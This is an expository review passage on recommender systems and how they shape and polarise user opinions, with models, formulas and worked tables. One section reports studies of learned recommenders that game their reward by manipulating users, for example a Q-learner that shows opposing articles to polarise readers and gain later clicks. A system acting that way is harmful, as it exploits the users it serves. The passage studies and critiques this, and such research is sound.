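Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a news aggregator and a reader who is anchored to her original opinion, so complete collapse is impossible. Her opinion $o_t$ lies between −1 and +1, and each article takes a position $s_t$ of either −1 or +1. After each recommendation, her opinion becomes

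$$o_{t+1} = \alpha\,o_0 + \beta\,o_t + \gamma\,s_t$$

The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1 and apply to her original opinion, her current opinion and the new article, in that order. She clicks with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 o_t s_t$, so she is more likely to click on articles that agree with her. The headline affects her opinion even if she doesn't click. Rossi and colleagues chose this assumption so that any bias in her opinion would come from the recommendations and not from what she chose to read.

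The aggregator tracks which position has the higher click rate. It shows that position with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other with probability $\varepsilon$. One position usually comes to dominate, and her average opinion then converges to

$$\frac{\alpha\,o_0 \pm \gamma\,(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}$$

with a plus sign if +1 dominates and a minus sign if −1 does. In one of their examples, the original opinion is 0.30, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are 0.15, and $\beta$ is 0.70. The formulas give these results:

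| Share of the less-clicked position ($\varepsilon$) | Opinion if +1 dominates | Opinion if −1 dominates | Click rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | −0.30 | 77% or 64% |
| 25% | 0.40 | −0.10 | 60% or 53% |
| 50% (fully random) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 50% |

With 5% randomness, the aggregator either doubles the strength of her opinion or reverses it. Early clicks can decide which, because both outcomes are possible for anyone whose original opinion is between −0.9 and 0.9. More generally, both are possible when $|o_0|$ is at most $(\gamma/\alpha)(1-2\varepsilon)$, so with more randomness, early clicks can decide the outcome for fewer people.

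Full randomness also changes her opinion, halving it from 0.30 to 0.15. As in the two-film case, keeping an opinion at 0.30 takes a mix of 65% of one position and 35% of the other. A reader who started at 0.10 would need 55% and 45%.

Rossi and colleagues also calculate what randomness costs. They compare each opinion with the one that fully random recommendation would produce, and call the difference the opinion distortion. Its size is

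$$\frac{\gamma}{\alpha+\gamma}(1-2\varepsilon)$$

For a reader who starts at zero, the gain in click rate over random recommendation is half of this fraction multiplied by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Halving the distortion therefore removes three quarters of the gain. With the same weights, raising $\varepsilon$ from 5% to 27.5% cuts the distortion from 0.45 to about 0.23 and the click rate from 70% to 55%. Rossi and colleagues prove that the relation between distortion and clicks depends only on the user, so the aggregator can't get more clicks for the same distortion by changing $\varepsilon$.

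De Pasquale and colleagues study a similar trade-off between engagement and polarisation. They simulate 100 users over 30 steps, with a system that occasionally recommends content that differs from a user's opinion.

Users may also protect themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who watch less when recommendations pull them away from their original opinion. Passive users drift the furthest. Users who steadily cut back return to their original opinion, but in the long run they get nothing from the platform. In the simulation, users do best when they cut back only as much as needed to keep the drift within a chosen limit. In another simulation, the platform shows a uniformly random item every 18 steps, and users who have already cut back and settled do not drift.

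### The same setting in different populations

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) extends the model by Rossi and colleagues to 500 users and 21 kinds of content spaced evenly between the two extremes. Its recommender uses softmax, with scores based on a user's likes, their viewing time and the content's overall popularity. Users stay mildly attached to their original opinions.

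Davidson and Ye vary the exploitation parameter from 2 to 20. Their scores have a different scale, so these values are not comparable with those above. Engagement rises with exploitation across this range. In a population that starts out mostly neutral, opinions also spread out and become more extreme. Above 16, the average distance from the mean opinion is about 34% higher than at the start, and a measure of extremism is about 69% higher. In a population already split into two camps, both measures fall below their starting values at every setting.

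An intermediate setting can produce a different result. In one run at 14 that starts from a neutral population, recommendations stay varied for about 800 steps. Then one mildly positive item, at 0.1, goes viral, and the system shows it to everybody from then on. Opinions gather between 0.1 and 0.2. The population becomes less polarised, but the original differences between its members mostly disappear. This does not happen in every run at 14, and it is much less likely when the system explores more or exploits more.

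## When randomisation polarises users or fails to widen their tastes

In most of the models so far, the system draws items separately for each user, and the items never change. Random exposure can do more harm when everyone sees the same random items, or when creators adapt their content to their audience.

### One random sequence for everyone

Hązła and colleagues study a broadcast that shows the whole population the same random item at each step, with every direction equally likely. They prove that, under biased assimilation with constant sensitivity, the angle between any two people's preferences tends to either 0 or 180 degrees. The population therefore ends up in at most two groups with opposite preferences. These preferences keep moving because the items keep changing, but the members of each group move together.

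If two viewers with a sensitivity of 0.1 have tastes 10 degrees apart, a random item midway between their tastes draws both towards it and narrows the gap to 9.1 degrees. An item at right angles to that midpoint widens the gap to 11.0 degrees, because one viewer slightly likes it and the other slightly dislikes it. Averaged over all possible items, the change in the gap is exactly zero. The gap fluctuates like a gambler's money in a fair game. It can no longer change once it reaches 0 degrees, where the viewers react identically to everything, or 180 degrees, where they always react in opposite ways.

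Because the average gap never changes, the chance that two viewers end up as opposites equals their initial gap divided by 180 degrees. That is about 6% for viewers who start 10 degrees apart and 50% for viewers who start 90 degrees apart. If initial tastes are spread evenly over all directions, the two groups are about the same size.

Hązła and colleagues describe the convergence as quite fast, but its speed depends on the sensitivity. With two genres, a small gap typically halves about every 6 items at a sensitivity of 1, and about every 300 items at 0.1. If the sensitivity starts at 0.1 and falls as $1/(t+10)$, the changes shrink so quickly that a gap of 10 degrees typically ends up between 8 and 12. So people whose tastes settle with experience would hardly polarise.

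Under the attraction rule, shared random items make users' preferences more alike. Each item moves all users the same share of the way towards it, so the difference between any two users shrinks by that share, whatever the item is. With a sensitivity of 0.1, 30 shared items remove 96% of the difference. If the system draws items separately for each user, preferences still gather around the catalogue average, as in the model by Lankireddy and colleagues.

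### A coin toss between two genres

Polarisation can also appear and disappear. Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021), in *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, study a broadcast in which all the items are at right angles to each other. Suppose the system tosses a coin at each step and shows everyone either the pure comedy or the pure horror film. As in the earlier lottery over these two films, a viewer's taste depends only on how many more times one film has been shown than the other, not on their order.

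Unlike the comedy lover at (0.8, −0.6), a viewer at (0.8, 0.6) likes both genres. With a sensitivity of 0.1, both viewers want almost nothing but comedy when comedy is 50 films ahead. When horror is 50 films ahead, the comedy lover hates horror, the other viewer loves it, and neither cares much about comedy.

A long series of coin tosses keeps returning to a tie, and at every tie both viewers have their original tastes back, so polarisation can't be permanent. But near-ties become rare. The chance that neither genre is more than 20 films ahead falls from about 17% after 10,000 films to 1.7% after a million. Gaitonde and colleagues use the term "weak polarisation" for this pattern, in which the population is very probably polarised at any late step but never stays polarised. If one genre is even slightly more likely than the other, its lead grows without limit and the polarisation becomes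 permanent.

Gaitonde and colleagues also prove that users polarise permanently under a rule where each item they like or dislike adds the same amount to their preference, however strong their reaction. The result holds for any number of genres and requires only that the items be distributed roughly uniformly.

### Separate draws for each user

If each user gets their own uniformly random items, biased assimilation no longer splits the population. Each user's taste drifts independently, so the population's tastes stay varied, but individuals still lose the taste they started with. With two genres and a sensitivity of 0.1, a user's taste typically drifts by about 20 degrees over 100 items and continues to drift. If the sensitivity falls as $1/(t+10)$, the drift typically stops at about 7 degrees, so uniform randomness comes close to preserving the taste. However, users dislike half of what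 they see when items are chosen this way.

Drawing separately for each user does not prevent polarisation if everyone's lottery favours the same direction. The earlier 70–30 lottery over the comedy and the mixed film would still pull most viewers who like these films towards one taste and most who dislike them towards its exact opposite.

Currin, Vallejo Vera and Khaledi-Nasab (2021), in *Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge*, also compared shared and separate samples. They simulated 1,000 people who mostly interact with like-minded others, which splits the population into two camps. They added a nudge equal to the average opinion of 30 randomly chosen people minus the population average. Opinions became lopsided or moved to one extreme when everyone received the same sample, but gathered in a single group around the neutral point when each person received their own.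 Separate samples both prevented camps from forming and dissolved existing ones.

Making people interact more often with those who disagreed with them did not break up the camps, and in many runs the population became more polarised or moved to one side. Very strong random nudges increased the number of extreme opinions. But nudges can be infrequent. In the simulations in *Depolarization of opinions on social networks through random nudges* (2022), a nudge probability of 1% was enough to mix the network and weaken its echo chambers.

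Depolarisation is easier in the model by Currin and colleagues than it would be under biased assimilation. The nudge moves a person up or down regardless of what they already believe, so nobody rejects a sample they disagree with. Random noise unrelated to anyone's opinion removed the camps too. The model also pulls every opinion back towards neutral when nothing else influences it.

On a social network, much of the content comes from other users, whose opinions are also changing. *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* (Alidou, Baligács and Hązła, 2025) models this without any broadcast. At each step, one randomly chosen person reacts to another's opinion by biased assimilation. The paper proves that the population still ends up in at most two opposed groups, however many topics there are. The result extends *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange*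 (2024), which covers a broader class of reactions.

The only exception is a population that starts out as two sets of people, with everyone in one set at right angles to everyone in the other, so that neither set can influence the other. Sets that are almost at right angles influence each other very slowly, which made the proof difficult. Alidou and colleagues do not establish how long polarisation takes. They also assume that anyone can meet anyone, so the proof doesn't cover networks where people hear only from their contacts.

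### Creators who follow their audience

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, let creators change as well as users. At each step, the system draws a creator separately for each user. The user's preference $p$ then responds to the creator's vector $q$ by biased assimilation. The creator reacts to the set $J$ of users who saw their work:

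$$\tilde q = q + \frac{\eta_c}{|J|}\sum_{p \in J} \mathrm{sgn}(p^\top q)\,p$$

The creator moves towards users who liked the content and away from those who disliked it, and the model then rescales $\tilde q$ to length 1. The number $\eta_c$ sets how fast creators adapt.

Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator always has at least some fixed positive chance of reaching every user, then all users and creators eventually gather around a single point or around two opposite points. This holds from almost every starting position, under three further assumptions:

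- Whenever a user's affinity for a creator isn't exactly zero, the strength of the user's reaction is at least some minimum $L$ and at most 1.
- Creators respond only to whether users like or dislike their content, and not to how much.
- The users' sensitivity $\eta_u$ is below one half, and $\eta_c$ is at most $\eta_u L/2$, so creators adapt at most half as fast as users.

The proof treats the polarised states as a trap:

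1. Once all users and creators are close to one point or its opposite, no recommendation can take them out of that state.
2. From almost any other state, some finite sequence of recommendations leads into the trap. Lin and colleagues construct it by first gathering all the users and all but one of the creators, and then bringing in the last creator.
3. If each creator has a chance of at least $p_0$ of reaching each user, then with $m$ users, a particular sequence of $T$ steps has a probability of at least $p_0^{mT}$. The chance of missing the trap in $K$ successive attempts is at most $(1-p_0^{mT})^K$, which tends to zero as $K$ grows.

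The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the probabilities in the proof are far too small to suggest one. With 50 creators, 100 users and softmax recommendation at an exploitation parameter of 1, $p_0$ is about 0.0027, and the proof's lower bound on the probability of a single particular step is about $10^{-257}$.

Separate draws do not prevent polarisation here because the creators link the users to one another. If one user pulls a creator towards horror, everyone who later sees that creator gets more horror. The theorem applies when every creator has a positive chance of reaching every user. An ordinary softmax recommender already meets this condition, so the theorem applies whether or not a platform adds a little random traffic to widen what users see, as some do. To avoid meeting the condition, a system has to rule out some matches completely.

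### Less polarisation through narrower recommendations

Lin and colleagues tested this by letting the system choose only from each user's $k$ best matches. They simulated 100 users and 50 creators, each represented by a ten-entry vector, for 1,000 steps, and repeated each simulation 100 times. Users and creators both had a sensitivity of 0.1, and users reacted in proportion to their affinity. The sensitivities and reaction rule break the theorem's assumptions about minimum reactions and slow creators, but the simulated populations still polarised.

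The polarisation score is the average absolute inner product between creators, which is 1 when all of them are identical or exact opposites. Variety is the variance of the content that the system recommends to a user. With an exploitation parameter of 1, the final averages were:

| Best matches allowed ($k$) | Polarisation score | Variety for each user | Average affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (all) | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
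| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Fifty random directions would produce a score of 0.27, so the creators stay about as varied as they were at the start when users see only their best match. Smaller values of $k$ allow more groups to survive. With $k$ = 10, for example, five groups of ten creators can persist, because each user's ten best matches all belong to the same group.

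The lost variety is less valuable than it looks. If the creators form two equal and opposite groups, softmax with an exploitation parameter of 1 shows users their own side 88% of the time and the other side 12%. This gives a variety of 0.42 and an average affinity of 0.76, the same as in the first row. All the variety in that row therefore comes from the 12% of recommendations that the user completely dislikes.

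But showing only the best match still collapses each user's preference. The policy prevents polarisation only because different users collapse onto different creators.

The population polarised faster when recommendations were more random. Lin and colleagues explain that creators adapt in similar directions when they all reach a similar mix of users. They found the same pattern in a simulation of 2,000 users and 2,000 creators, with starting vectors taken from MovieLens film ratings. Under uniformly random recommendation, the polarisation score reached 1.00 and the average affinity fell to 0.00, because each user saw equal amounts of content they loved and hated. Showing only the best match reduced the polarisation score to 0.20.

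Removing only content that users dislike does not solve the problem either. In the smaller simulation, when the system hid every creator with a negative affinity, the score was still 0.97, and the creators became almost identical. Nothing pushed users and creators apart any more, but the recommendations were still broad enough to draw them together. When the system required an affinity of at least 0.71, the score fell to 0.30.

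Polarisation also weakened when Lin and colleagues fixed some entries of the users' vectors, to represent traits that recommendations can't change. They suggest this could be one reason real platforms are less polarised than the theorem predicts.

### Simulated users who try to escape

Another test of randomisation is whether it helps people who want to explore. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate 200 film viewers over eight rounds, with profiles based on real MovieLens users. Each viewer took part in two versions, one with instructions to watch some films outside their usual taste and one with instructions to rely on the recommender.

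Feng and colleagues divide the number of genres the system recommends to the active viewers by the number it recommends to the passive ones, and call the average of this ratio the bubble escape potential. A higher value is supposed to mean that a user's efforts to explore have more effect. The value was 1.24 for TiCoSeRec, a recommender that relies on the order of a user's past choices, and 1.35 for fully random recommendation.

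They then replaced between 10% and 90% of the recommendations with random films, using TiCoSeRec and a second recommender, LightGCN. The score fell slightly at first, reached its lowest point at about 30% randomness and returned to its original level only at about 70%. Feng and colleagues conclude that mild randomisation does not relieve filter bubbles.

This conclusion depends on using a ratio. Suppose the active viewers see 12 genres and the passive viewers see 9, which gives a score of 1.33. If random films add two genres to what each group sees, the score falls to 14/11, or 1.27, although both groups now see more genres.

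The score for fully random recommendation is also puzzling. A random recommender ignores what users do, so lists of equal length should contain the same number of genres on average, giving a ratio of 1. Feng and colleagues also set the active viewers' activity to the highest level, so the reported 1.35 may only mean that these viewers looked at more pages, in which case the score partly measures how much people browse. The simulated viewers also kept fixed profiles, so the experiment tests exposure and not whether randomisation widens taste.

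### Randomness within a short list

The simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues is also partly random. Whenever a simulated user follows the recommender, they pick from its 20 highest-scoring items, with probabilities based on the scores. The researchers ran eight recommenders for 24 simulated months, with 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm listeners.

Picking randomly from a short list didn't prevent demand from concentrating. With a recommender called SpectralCF on the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient of sales across items rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. (The Gini coefficient is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for all the sales.) Random choice can't spread demand widely when almost everyone's list is drawn from the same few items, and in an initial test SpectralCF's recommendations covered only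 1.7% of the catalogue, or about 25 of 1,448 items.

The decline in each user's variety over time, mentioned earlier, is harder to interpret because it appeared at every level of recommender use, including zero. The rule for unaided choices can produce such a decline by itself, since it draws 40% of the options from items popular with everyone and another 40% from the user's own past favourites.

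The measure of individual variety can also count exploration as narrowing. Barlacchi and colleagues calculate a Gini coefficient over only the items a person has already consumed. Someone who has played two artists five times each has a coefficient of 0, the most even possible. If they then play a third artist once, the coefficient rises to 0.24, which the researchers would interpret as less variety.

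### Whose variety counts

Measures of the whole population can give conflicting results too. In the simulations by Lin and colleagues, the average distance between creators is about 1.4 if their directions are random, 1.0 if they form two equal and opposite groups, and 0 if they are identical. The polarisation score is 1 for both the opposite groups and the identical creators. When the researchers rewarded the system for recommending more varied films in the MovieLens simulation, both the average distance and polarisation rose, probably because the two opposed groups became more equal in size.

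Uniformly random recommendation can therefore look like a success or a failure, depending on the setting and on whether the measure covers the population or the individual:

| Policy and setting | Tastes across the population | What each user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Shared random items, biased assimilation | Two opposed groups | All kinds of content, half of it disliked |
| Separate random items, biased assimilation | Varied, but individuals drift | All kinds of content, half of it disliked |
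| Random items, attraction | Nearly everyone alike | All kinds of content |
| Random recommendation, adapting creators | One group or two opposed groups | Whatever the remaining groups produce |
| Best match only, adapting creators | Varied | One kind of content |

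## How a system can steer preferences on purpose

A designer can build a recommender with the explicit goal of changing users' tastes. Steering can also happen by accident, when a system trained for something else, usually engagement, scores better after its users' tastes have changed.

### Winning users over to one option

Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir (2024), in *Influencing Bandits*, study a recommender that tries to raise the share of users who favour a chosen option. Suppose a film service wants more comedy fans, perhaps because it owns a lot of comedies, and all its users are either comedy fans or horror fans. An imaginary urn stands for the population and holds a comedy ball or a horror ball for each unit of support. At each step:

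1. A user arrives. The chance that they are a comedy fan equals the share of comedy balls in the urn.
2. The system sees which group they belong to and shows them a comedy or a horror film.
3. If they like the film, the urn gains a ball of that genre. If they dislike it, the urn gains a ball of the other genre.

The urn describes a population, so it can't show whether any one person's taste has collapsed. Nadkarni and colleagues compare it to restaurant reviews, where one customer's rating influences later customers.

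Suppose comedy fans like 90% of comedies and 30% of horror films, while horror fans like 40% of comedies and 80% of horror films. A horror fan who sees a comedy adds a comedy ball 40% of the time. A horror fan who sees a horror film adds a comedy ball only when they dislike it, which is 20% of the time. To steer preferences towards comedy, the system should therefore show horror fans comedies, even though they like comedies half as often as horror films. It should show comedy fans comedies too, because these add a comedy ball 90% of the time, compared with 70% for horror films.

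In general, the optimal rule is to show a user the promoted option if their chance of liking it is greater than their chance of disliking the alternative. This can lead to odd choices, such as promoting comedy by showing horror films. If comedy fans liked 70% of comedies but only 10% of horror films, showing them horror would add a comedy ball 90% of the time, compared with 70% for showing them a comedy. This result assumes that disliking one genre helps the other as much as liking the other would.

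Let $d_1$ be the chance that a comedy fan's visit adds a horror ball, and $d_2$ the chance that a horror fan's visit adds a comedy ball. Under a fixed policy, the share of comedy fans converges to

$$z_\infty = \frac{d_2}{d_1+d_2}$$

The starting share does not appear in this formula. For the example, it gives:

| Policy | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Long-run share of comedy fans | Films liked in the long run |
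|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal steering (comedies for everyone) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 80% | 80% |
| Each user's favourite genre | 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% | 87% |
| Coin toss | 0.2 | 0.3 | 60% | 60% |

Steering lowers the share of films that users like by only about 7 percentage points compared with giving everyone their favourite. The coin toss also shifts preferences, and would bring the share of comedy fans to 60% whether it started at 90% or 10%.

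The optimal rule is designed to maximise the share of comedy fans only at the next step, but Nadkarni and colleagues prove that it also maximises the long-run share. The rule doesn't depend on the current share, so the system doesn't have to measure the whole population.

### Learning how to steer before tastes harden

A system that doesn't know the four liking rates has to learn them while it steers. Meanwhile, the urn fills up, and each new ball matters less. If the urn starts with ten balls, the first new ball can change the share of comedy fans by several percentage points, but the thousandth changes it by less than a tenth of a point. For an urn that starts with $N_0$ balls, the expected share after $t$ users is approximately

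$$z_t = z_\infty + (z_0 - z_\infty)\left(1+\frac{t}{N_0}\right)^{-(d_1+d_2)}$$

If two of the first ten balls are comedy, steering from the start raises comedy's share to about 74% after 1,000 users. If the system tosses a coin for the first 100 users and then starts steering, the share reaches about 69%.

Nadkarni and colleagues also study a version with constant influence, in which balls change colour but the total number stays fixed. The optimal rule and the long-run share are the same as before, but the share converges exponentially. With the same ten balls, both the immediate and the delayed policy would reach 80% well before the thousandth user, so the delay would have no lasting effect on the share.

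Nadkarni and colleagues test two ways of learning. The first, explore-then-commit, chooses recommendations by coin toss for a set number of users, estimates the liking rates and then follows the optimal rule for those estimates. For the special case in which the two groups are mirror images, they suggest a trial of $8\log(T)/\Delta^2$ users, where $T$ is the total number of users and $\Delta$ is the difference between a user's chance of liking one option and their chance of disliking the other. With 1,000 users and a difference of 0.6, the trial needs about 154 users. With a difference of 0.2, as in the film example, the formula gives about 1,380, which is more than the 1,000 users available.

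The other method is Thompson sampling. The system keeps a probability distribution for each liking rate, draws one value from each distribution, acts as if those values were correct and updates the distributions after the user's reaction. It experiments less as its estimates improve, and it doesn't need to know $T$. In simulations of 1,000 users, repeated 1,000 times, it won over more users than explore-then-commit, even when explore-then-commit used the best possible trial length.

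The theory behind these methods is weaker than the simulations. Nadkarni and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for both, but they measure regret at each step against the best choice for the population as it is at that step. This leaves out the lasting damage from an early mistake, and the bounds are the same whether or not tastes harden. The proof for Thompson sampling also treats the share of users who see each option as a constant strictly between 0 and 1. But if a constant share of users kept seeing the wrong option, regret would grow in proportion to time, not logarithmically.

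Steering is also harder to sustain if users can leave. In a preliminary simulation, two recommenders promote opposite options, and users from two groups tend to return to the recommender whose suggestions they have liked. Depending on how often users like the suggestions, either one recommender attracts most users in both groups, or each attracts most of a different group.

### Rewards for making users more predictable

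A system can have an incentive to change its users even if nobody has chosen a target. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender whose designers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

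Krueger and colleagues show that making a system short-sighted, so that it counts only the immediate reward, can fail to stop it from steering users. A short-sighted system should have no incentive to change a user, because the reward for doing so comes later. In their test, a learner chooses at each step between "defect" and "cooperate". Cooperating lowers the reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. A learner that counts only the immediate reward should always defect, and ordinary short-sighted learners nearly always did.

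They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each learner was still short-sighted, but those that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier choices, so they scored higher and the procedure copied them. A company that compares versions of its recommender over several weeks and keeps the most engaging one would be making a similar selection by hand.

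Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed even without this outer selection. In three of five runs, a short-sighted version cooperated 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so cooperation usually followed cooperation, and it wrongly credited the current action with the reward for the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service, assuming that users become more interested in a topic when they see it in the top position, and return more often when they like the top article. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. They tried to remove the incentive to influence users by rotating the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked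 in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### A system that polarises its users first

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps, so the system has a direct incentive to change users. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace this incentive with a causal diagram. A recommendation affects the user's hidden preferences, these affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the reward. They say a system exploits "user tampering" if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

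One simulated system makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system on five such users. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and then mostly left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. Centrist users, whose preferences it couldn't usefully change, mostly saw what they already liked.

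The system uses the middle phase because losing some clicks at first can gain it more later. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. If 20 left-wing articles follow, the system gains clicks overall if the right-wing article raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 1.5 percentage points.

The researchers built this response into the simulated users, so the experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect, not that real users respond this way. They also report that a simple alternative earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to the source with the most clicks. This comparison doesn't quite establish Kasirzadeh and Evans's conclusion that a system could do about as well without tampering, because about three of the ten random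 articles come from the opposing side. The alternative therefore also polarises users, although it isn't designed to.

It is unclear how much of this applies to current platforms. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommenders, but De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these methods were still largely experimental and not widely deployed.

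### Measuring a shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues first proposed a remedy in a short paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021). They argued against restraining a system by making it short-sighted, because short-sighted systems can also shift preferences. They recommended that designers instead predict the shift a system would cause and penalise it during training.

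In their full 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, like the angles in the earlier film examples. The users start at around 130 degrees and gradually adopt preferences that their feed seems likely to satisfy, as people may do when they come to like what is readily available. The researchers also made users more predictable near 80 degrees and especially near 270. At 270 degrees, a user is about 55 times as likely to pick a perfect match as an equally common item with an affinity of zero, compared with 2.7 times at 80 degrees. A recommender can therefore get more engagement by moving users' preferences to 270 degrees.

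To evaluate a recommender, Carroll and colleagues added up the affinities of the items that users chose. They did this three times, using the users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendation:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
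| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the items its users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted system shifted preferences in the same direction, but by less.

A short-sighted system can change users' tastes without planning to. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the best-match policy collapses preferences even though it optimises only the next recommendation. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish between having no incentive to change preferences and having an incentive to preserve them.

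The long-run version of the penalised system kept users much closer to their initial preferences. Its engagement fell by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as only slightly lower. It also had the highest sum of all three scores, but this is less informative than it seems because the penalised systems were trained to maximise that sum.

Because real designers can't observe preferences, the researchers also trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, and used it to predict how preferences would respond to a new recommender. A penalised system trained only on these predictions achieved a total of 15.5, almost as high as the 16.1 for one trained on the simulated users themselves. The network ranked the penalised and unpenalised systems correctly, but it overestimated the total for the harmful, unpenalised long-run system, predicting 8.9 when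 the true figure was 6.3.

The estimates get worse if the designer assumes the wrong rule for how people choose. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the environment so that a long-run system could gain from manipulation, which may not be true of every real service.

Random recommendation stands in here for having no recommender, but it still changes users' preferences. Under it, preferences drifted from 130 degrees towards 80, whereas the long-run system pushed them in the opposite direction. A later section discusses whether such a drift is acceptable, which is a question about autonomy.

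### Engagement, polarisation and drift in one objective

Control theory can make the trade-off more explicit. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) assign a penalty to each outcome the designer cares about and derive the policy that minimises the total penalty over time.

For one user and one topic, let $x$ be the user's opinion, $x_\circ$ their inner belief and $u$ the position of the recommended content. The opinion changes at the rate

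$$\dot x = -a\,(x - x_\circ) + (u - x)$$

The first term pulls the user back to their inner belief with strength $a$, and the second pulls them towards the recommendation. The running cost is

$$-w_E\,xu + w_P\,x^2 + w_D\,(x-x_\circ)^2 + w_U\,u^2$$

The four weights are the designer's choices:

- $w_E$ rewards recommendations that agree with the user, as a proxy for engagement.
- $w_P$ penalises extreme opinions.
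- $w_D$ penalises drift from the uncontrolled baseline, the opinion the user would settle on without recommendations. For a single user, this is simply their inner belief.
- $w_U$ penalises strong recommendations.

The full model has many users and topics, and it includes how users influence one another and how one topic influences another. An additional term can discourage very different recommendations for connected users.

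Mariano and Frasca prove that the problem has a unique best policy, and that this policy brings opinions to a stable state, if the engagement reward isn't too large. In the one-user case, their condition is

$$w_D + w_P > \frac{w_E^2}{4w_U}$$

The right-hand side comes from choosing the recommendation that minimises the designer's cost for a given opinion $x$. This recommendation is $u = w_E x/(2w_U)$, and it lowers the cost by $w_E^2x^2/(4w_U)$. If this reduction outweighs the penalties on the opinion itself, the cost may keep falling as the opinion becomes more extreme.

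For example, take a user with an inner belief of 0.3, and set $a = 1$, $w_D = 1$, $w_P = 0.5$ and $w_U = 1$. The best policy brings the opinion to the level with the lowest running cost:

| Engagement weight $w_E$ | Where the opinion settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 2.4 | 0.77 |

The condition holds for weights up to about 2.45. It is sufficient but not necessary, and in this example a lowest cost still exists for weights a little above that. From 2.75 upwards, no lowest cost exists, because the system can always reduce the cost by pushing the opinion further. Mariano and Frasca show more generally that an excessive engagement reward can make opinions grow without limit, increase disagreement, or leave the problem with no optimal policy.

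A user's opinion can drift even when the system penalises drift. With no reward for engagement, the policy still moves this user from 0.3 to 0.16, because the formula penalises both strong opinions and strong recommendations. A neutral recommendation, $u = 0$, pulls the user towards zero, so it is not the same as having no recommender. To hold the user at 0.3, the system has to keep recommending content at exactly 0.3. An engagement weight of about 1.67 would do this, but only because the other terms happen to cancel out.

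Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, construct policies for cases where the problem is well behaved. They first calculate the best steady state and then a feedback rule that brings everyone to it. The ideal rule may base each user's recommendations on the current opinions of the entire network, so they also design rules that use only specified users' opinions. They find that these restricted rules perform worse.

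Both papers assume that the designer knows the social network, everyone's inner beliefs and how strongly people respond. They also allow $u$ to take any value, whereas a real service has to choose from its catalogue.

### What a lottery and a feedback policy need to know

The lotteries that hold or move a preference by setting a dominant eigenvector use the same probabilities throughout. A state-dependent policy adjusts its recommendations to the user's current state, so the two approaches need different information:

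| Method | Needed in advance | Needed at each recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Designed lottery (Dean and Morgenstern) | Item vectors, the target preference and the form of the response rule | Nothing |
| Preference-shaping rule (Nadkarni and colleagues) | Each group's liking rates, or time to learn them | The user's group |
| Penalised training (Carroll and colleagues) | Past interactions and a rule for how people choose | The user's history |
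| Optimal feedback (Mariano and Frasca) | The network, inner beliefs and strength of response | Current opinions, possibly everyone's |

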